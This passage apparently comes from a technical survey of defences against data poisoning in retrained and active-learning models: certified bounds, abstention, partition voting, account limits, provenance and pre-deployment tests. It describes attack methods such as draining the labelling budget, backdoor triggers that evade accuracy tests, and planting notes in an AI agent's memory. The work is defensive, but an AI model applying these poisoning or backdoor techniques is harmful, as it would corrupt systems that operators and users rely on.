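Many other guarantees against poisoning assume that the attacker changes a fixed dataset once, before training. But when a model keeps retraining, an attacker can watch what it learns and change tactics. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, bound the long-run average harm such an attacker can do. Their framework applies in principle to any learning algorithm, but they compute the bound only for estimating an average and for linear classifiers.

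One use of the bound is to choose how strongly a model should resist new data. In the simplest example, the model estimates an average, and a setting $\sigma$ pulls the estimate towards zero. Suppose the true average is 2, and an attacker supplies 5% of the points, always sending the highest value allowed, 10. Without the pull, the estimate settles around 2.4. With $\sigma = 0.25$, it settles around 1.92, which is closer to the truth, but the same setting would give 1.6 if nobody attacked. How strong the pull should be therefore depends on how likely an attack is.

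Bose and colleagues assume that the attacker can see everything the model has learned but has a fixed chance of supplying each training item. With active selection, that chance depends on the current model and how well the attacker can predict its scores. In ALA, it was nearly one half in the first batch and close to zero afterwards. To use their guarantee, an operator would have to keep the attacker's chance below a known limit in every round.

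### Letting the model abstain

A model that can abstain doesn't have to guess on an attacker's inputs. In *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) consider a stream of ordinary inputs into which an attacker can insert any number of others. For each input, the model predicts a label or abstains, then receives the correct label. Every wrong prediction counts as an error, but an abstention counts as one only if the input was ordinary.

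A simple case shows why letting the model abstain helps. Suppose every program has a score between 0 and 1, the scores of ordinary programs are spread evenly, and all programs above some unknown threshold are malicious. The model has seen a harmless program at 0.4 and a malicious one at 0.6, so the threshold lies in the gap between them. When a program falls in the gap, the model predicts whichever label would leave the wider gap if correct. If the prediction is wrong, the gap shrinks by at least half. After at most 20 mistakes, the gap is less than a millionth wide, and the model can abstain on everything inside it because ordinary programs almost never fall there. If the model always had to answer, the attacker could keep placing programs in the gap and causing mistakes indefinitely.

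The general results use the VC dimension $d$, the largest number of inputs that a family of rules can label in every possible combination. It is 1 for thresholds. If the operator knows the distribution of ordinary inputs, Goel and colleagues' method keeps the total error over $T$ inputs to the order of $d^2 \log T$. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, improved this to at most

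$$\frac{d\,\log(1+T)}{\log(4/3)}$$

mistakes, with an expected two abstentions on ordinary inputs. For $d = 10$ and a million inputs, that is 480 mistakes, however many of the inputs come from the attacker.

Those guarantees are strong, but they depend on knowing what ordinary inputs look like, and an operator who faces a distribution shift rarely knows this. Edelman and Goel (2026) proved in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that without this knowledge an attacker can force the error up to the order of $\sqrt{T}$, even when $d$ is 1. For a million inputs, that is on the order of 1,000 errors, compared with 20 for the threshold model. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, gave the first guarantee of this kind for every family with a finite $d$, provided that the attacker fixes the inserted inputs in advance.

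Blanchard and colleagues then found the best possible trade-off against such attackers. The operator can keep mistakes to the order of $T^{\alpha}$ and needless abstentions to the order of $dT^{1-\alpha}$, for any $0 \le \alpha < 1$. They also have similar results against attackers who respond to the model, for some families of rules, including linear classifiers. Abstention matters particularly for linear classifiers because, as Edelman and Goel note, earlier work showed that no method can learn them robustly under clean-label attacks if it must always answer.

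These proofs allow an inserted item to affect everything the model does later, but they fit active learning badly because they assume more labels than an active learner gets. Goel and colleagues' model receives the correct label after every input. Blanchard and colleagues also cover a version in which the model receives no label after abstaining, but it still receives one after every prediction. An active learner gets labels for only a few items, and uncertainty sampling chooses the ones the model is unsure about.

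An attacker could exploit this even in the threshold example by submitting programs with scores just inside the edge of the gap. The model's predictions for them would be correct, but each label would barely narrow the gap, so the attacker could use up the labelling budget without causing any mistakes. If the operator stopped checking such predictions, the model would no longer be corrected when it was wrong, and the limit on mistakes would no longer hold.

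The proofs also assume that annotators never err and that one fixed rule determines every label, which rules out concept drift in the strict sense. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025), a master's thesis at ETH Zürich, corrects some inaccuracies in Goel and colleagues' proofs and extends the approach to randomly wrong labels, but only for thresholds.

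### Voting among models trained on separate data

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, limit the influence of each training item by splitting the training set into many parts, training a separate model on each part, and letting the models vote. A fixed formula assigns each item to a part using only the item's own content, so adding an item can't move the others to different parts. One added or deleted item can therefore change only one model and one vote.

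If 31 of 50 models call a photograph a dog and 12 call it a cat, "dog" leads by 19 votes. Each addition or deletion can switch at most one vote from dog to cat, which narrows the lead by two, so nine additions or deletions cannot change the answer. Altering an existing item counts as a deletion and an addition, so the same lead protects against only four alterations.

The strength of the guarantee depends heavily on the task, because each model sees only a small part of the data. For at least half of the test images, the answer was correct and provably safe against more than 500 added images on handwritten digits, 20 on traffic signs and nine on CIFAR-10. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the protection also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger does nothing without poisoned training data, so it is one of the few defences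 that don't require knowing what the trigger looks like. But the ALA attacker poisoned 50 images on CIFAR-10, well above the nine that the guarantee covers for half of the test images.

Improvements to the method may soon reach a limit. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) lets several models share each small portion of the data to strengthen the guarantee. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), if its conjecture is true, both methods are already within a constant factor of the best possible defence when they use the most data-efficient learner.

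Active selection breaks the guarantee if the operator takes the obvious approach of selecting items with one model and then splitting the labelled items into parts. Suppose an attacker's item displaces one honest item in the first batch, which makes two changes to the training set, a deletion and an addition. The model retrained on that batch scores the pool slightly differently, and 40 of its next 100 choices change as a result. Those 40 deletions and 40 additions bring the total to 82 changes, far more than nine, although the attacker added only one item.

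The operator could avoid this by splitting the pool before selecting any items. Each model would start from the same trusted version, select only from its own part of the pool, and retrain only on the labels for the items it selected. An attacker's item could affect every later choice in its own part but none in the others, so it would still change only one vote. Levine and Feizi's proof covers any training procedure that depends only on its own part of the data and always gives the same result for the same data. It should therefore cover this arrangement if each part has its own fixed budget and annotators label each item without regard to the others.

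The difficulty is that there are too few labels. If 100 labels were split among 50 models, each model would get two. Levine and Feizi's second method would help, because it lets every model learn from all the unlabelled data. However, its guarantee covers only false labels and assumes that the unlabelled data are trustworthy. It would suit an operator who trusts the sensors but not the annotators, which is usually the reverse of the situation with an open pool.

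### Safeguards around the model

Other defences, such as robust training, retraining the feature extractor, MalSets and MedBN, change the model to weaken one kind of attack. An operator can also control whose items enter training, which answers annotators may give, and which version of the model is deployed. Researchers have tested few of these measures against attacks on selection.

Limiting how many labelled items each source can contribute addresses the concentration of poison directly. The limit has to apply to the items selected for labelling, because a source's share of a batch can be far larger than its share of the pool. With a limit of two items per account, an attacker who wants 25 places in a batch of 100 needs 13 accounts. Kloft and Laskov's tests show that an attack can fail when the attacker's share is small enough, but they set that share directly and didn't test whether account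 limits could enforce it. Gmail's experience with spammers who create thousands of accounts suggests that such limits need strong checks on new accounts.

Records of where each item came from make these limits possible. They also let an operator remove everything a suspicious account has sent and retrain without it. In *Forget to Improve*, checking origins helped keep planted notes out of an AI agent's memory. Those experiments did not involve choosing items for annotators, so they do not show the same benefit for active learning, though it is reasonable to expect it.

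Miller and colleagues propose letting annotators reject an item as "unknown". This might have removed the superimposed digits in their experiment, but they didn't test it. The SageMaker trial offered an "unsure" option, but it stopped very few of the poisoned images. An unpoisoned picture of an unfamiliar product is probably more likely to be marked "unknown" than a picture of a Rottweiler with faint noise on it. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues consider teaching annotators to look for triggers, but note that an attacker can change a trigger's appearance to make it hard to describe.

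If annotators may be dishonest, an operator can give each item to several of them. The 2019 review of defences describes a method of combining crowdsourced labels that withstood hostile workers and identified them so that the operator could block them. The method does not protect against poisoned items that honest workers label correctly.

Monitoring user queries might expose an attacker who is learning how the model scores inputs. Miller and colleagues argue that random queries look so unlike real inputs that an operator could spot even a few dozen of them. The Double-Cross attack is harder to catch this way because its queries are real photographs with faint noise added.

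Before deploying a retrained model, the operator can test it on held-out data that outsiders could not have influenced. Kloft and Laskov tried this with 500 ordinary requests to the web server and found that an alarm limit of 0.5% was high enough to avoid needless interruptions. They suggest collecting new training data for a period such as 24 hours and checking the false-alarm rate before applying the update. For a model that has to adapt, the held-out data must also include trusted examples of the new conditions, or the test will measure only how well the model performs under the old ones.

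An ordinary accuracy test will usually miss a backdoor. A backdoor that works 94% of the time may not lower the score at all if no test photograph carries the trigger, and it lowers the score by less than 0.1 percentage points if one photograph in 1,000 does. In the ALA experiments, the poisoned models were about as accurate on clean images as the unpoisoned one.

When a test reveals a problem, restoring an earlier version is much faster than waiting for new labels to repair the model, a repair that took many months in the malware experiments with wrong labels. But restoring also discards whatever the model has legitimately learned since, so the operator should keep the labelled items and a record of their origins, and retrain without the suspicious ones. The operator also needs a saved version that is clean, and a backdoor that passes the tests for several rounds will be in the versions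 saved during those rounds.
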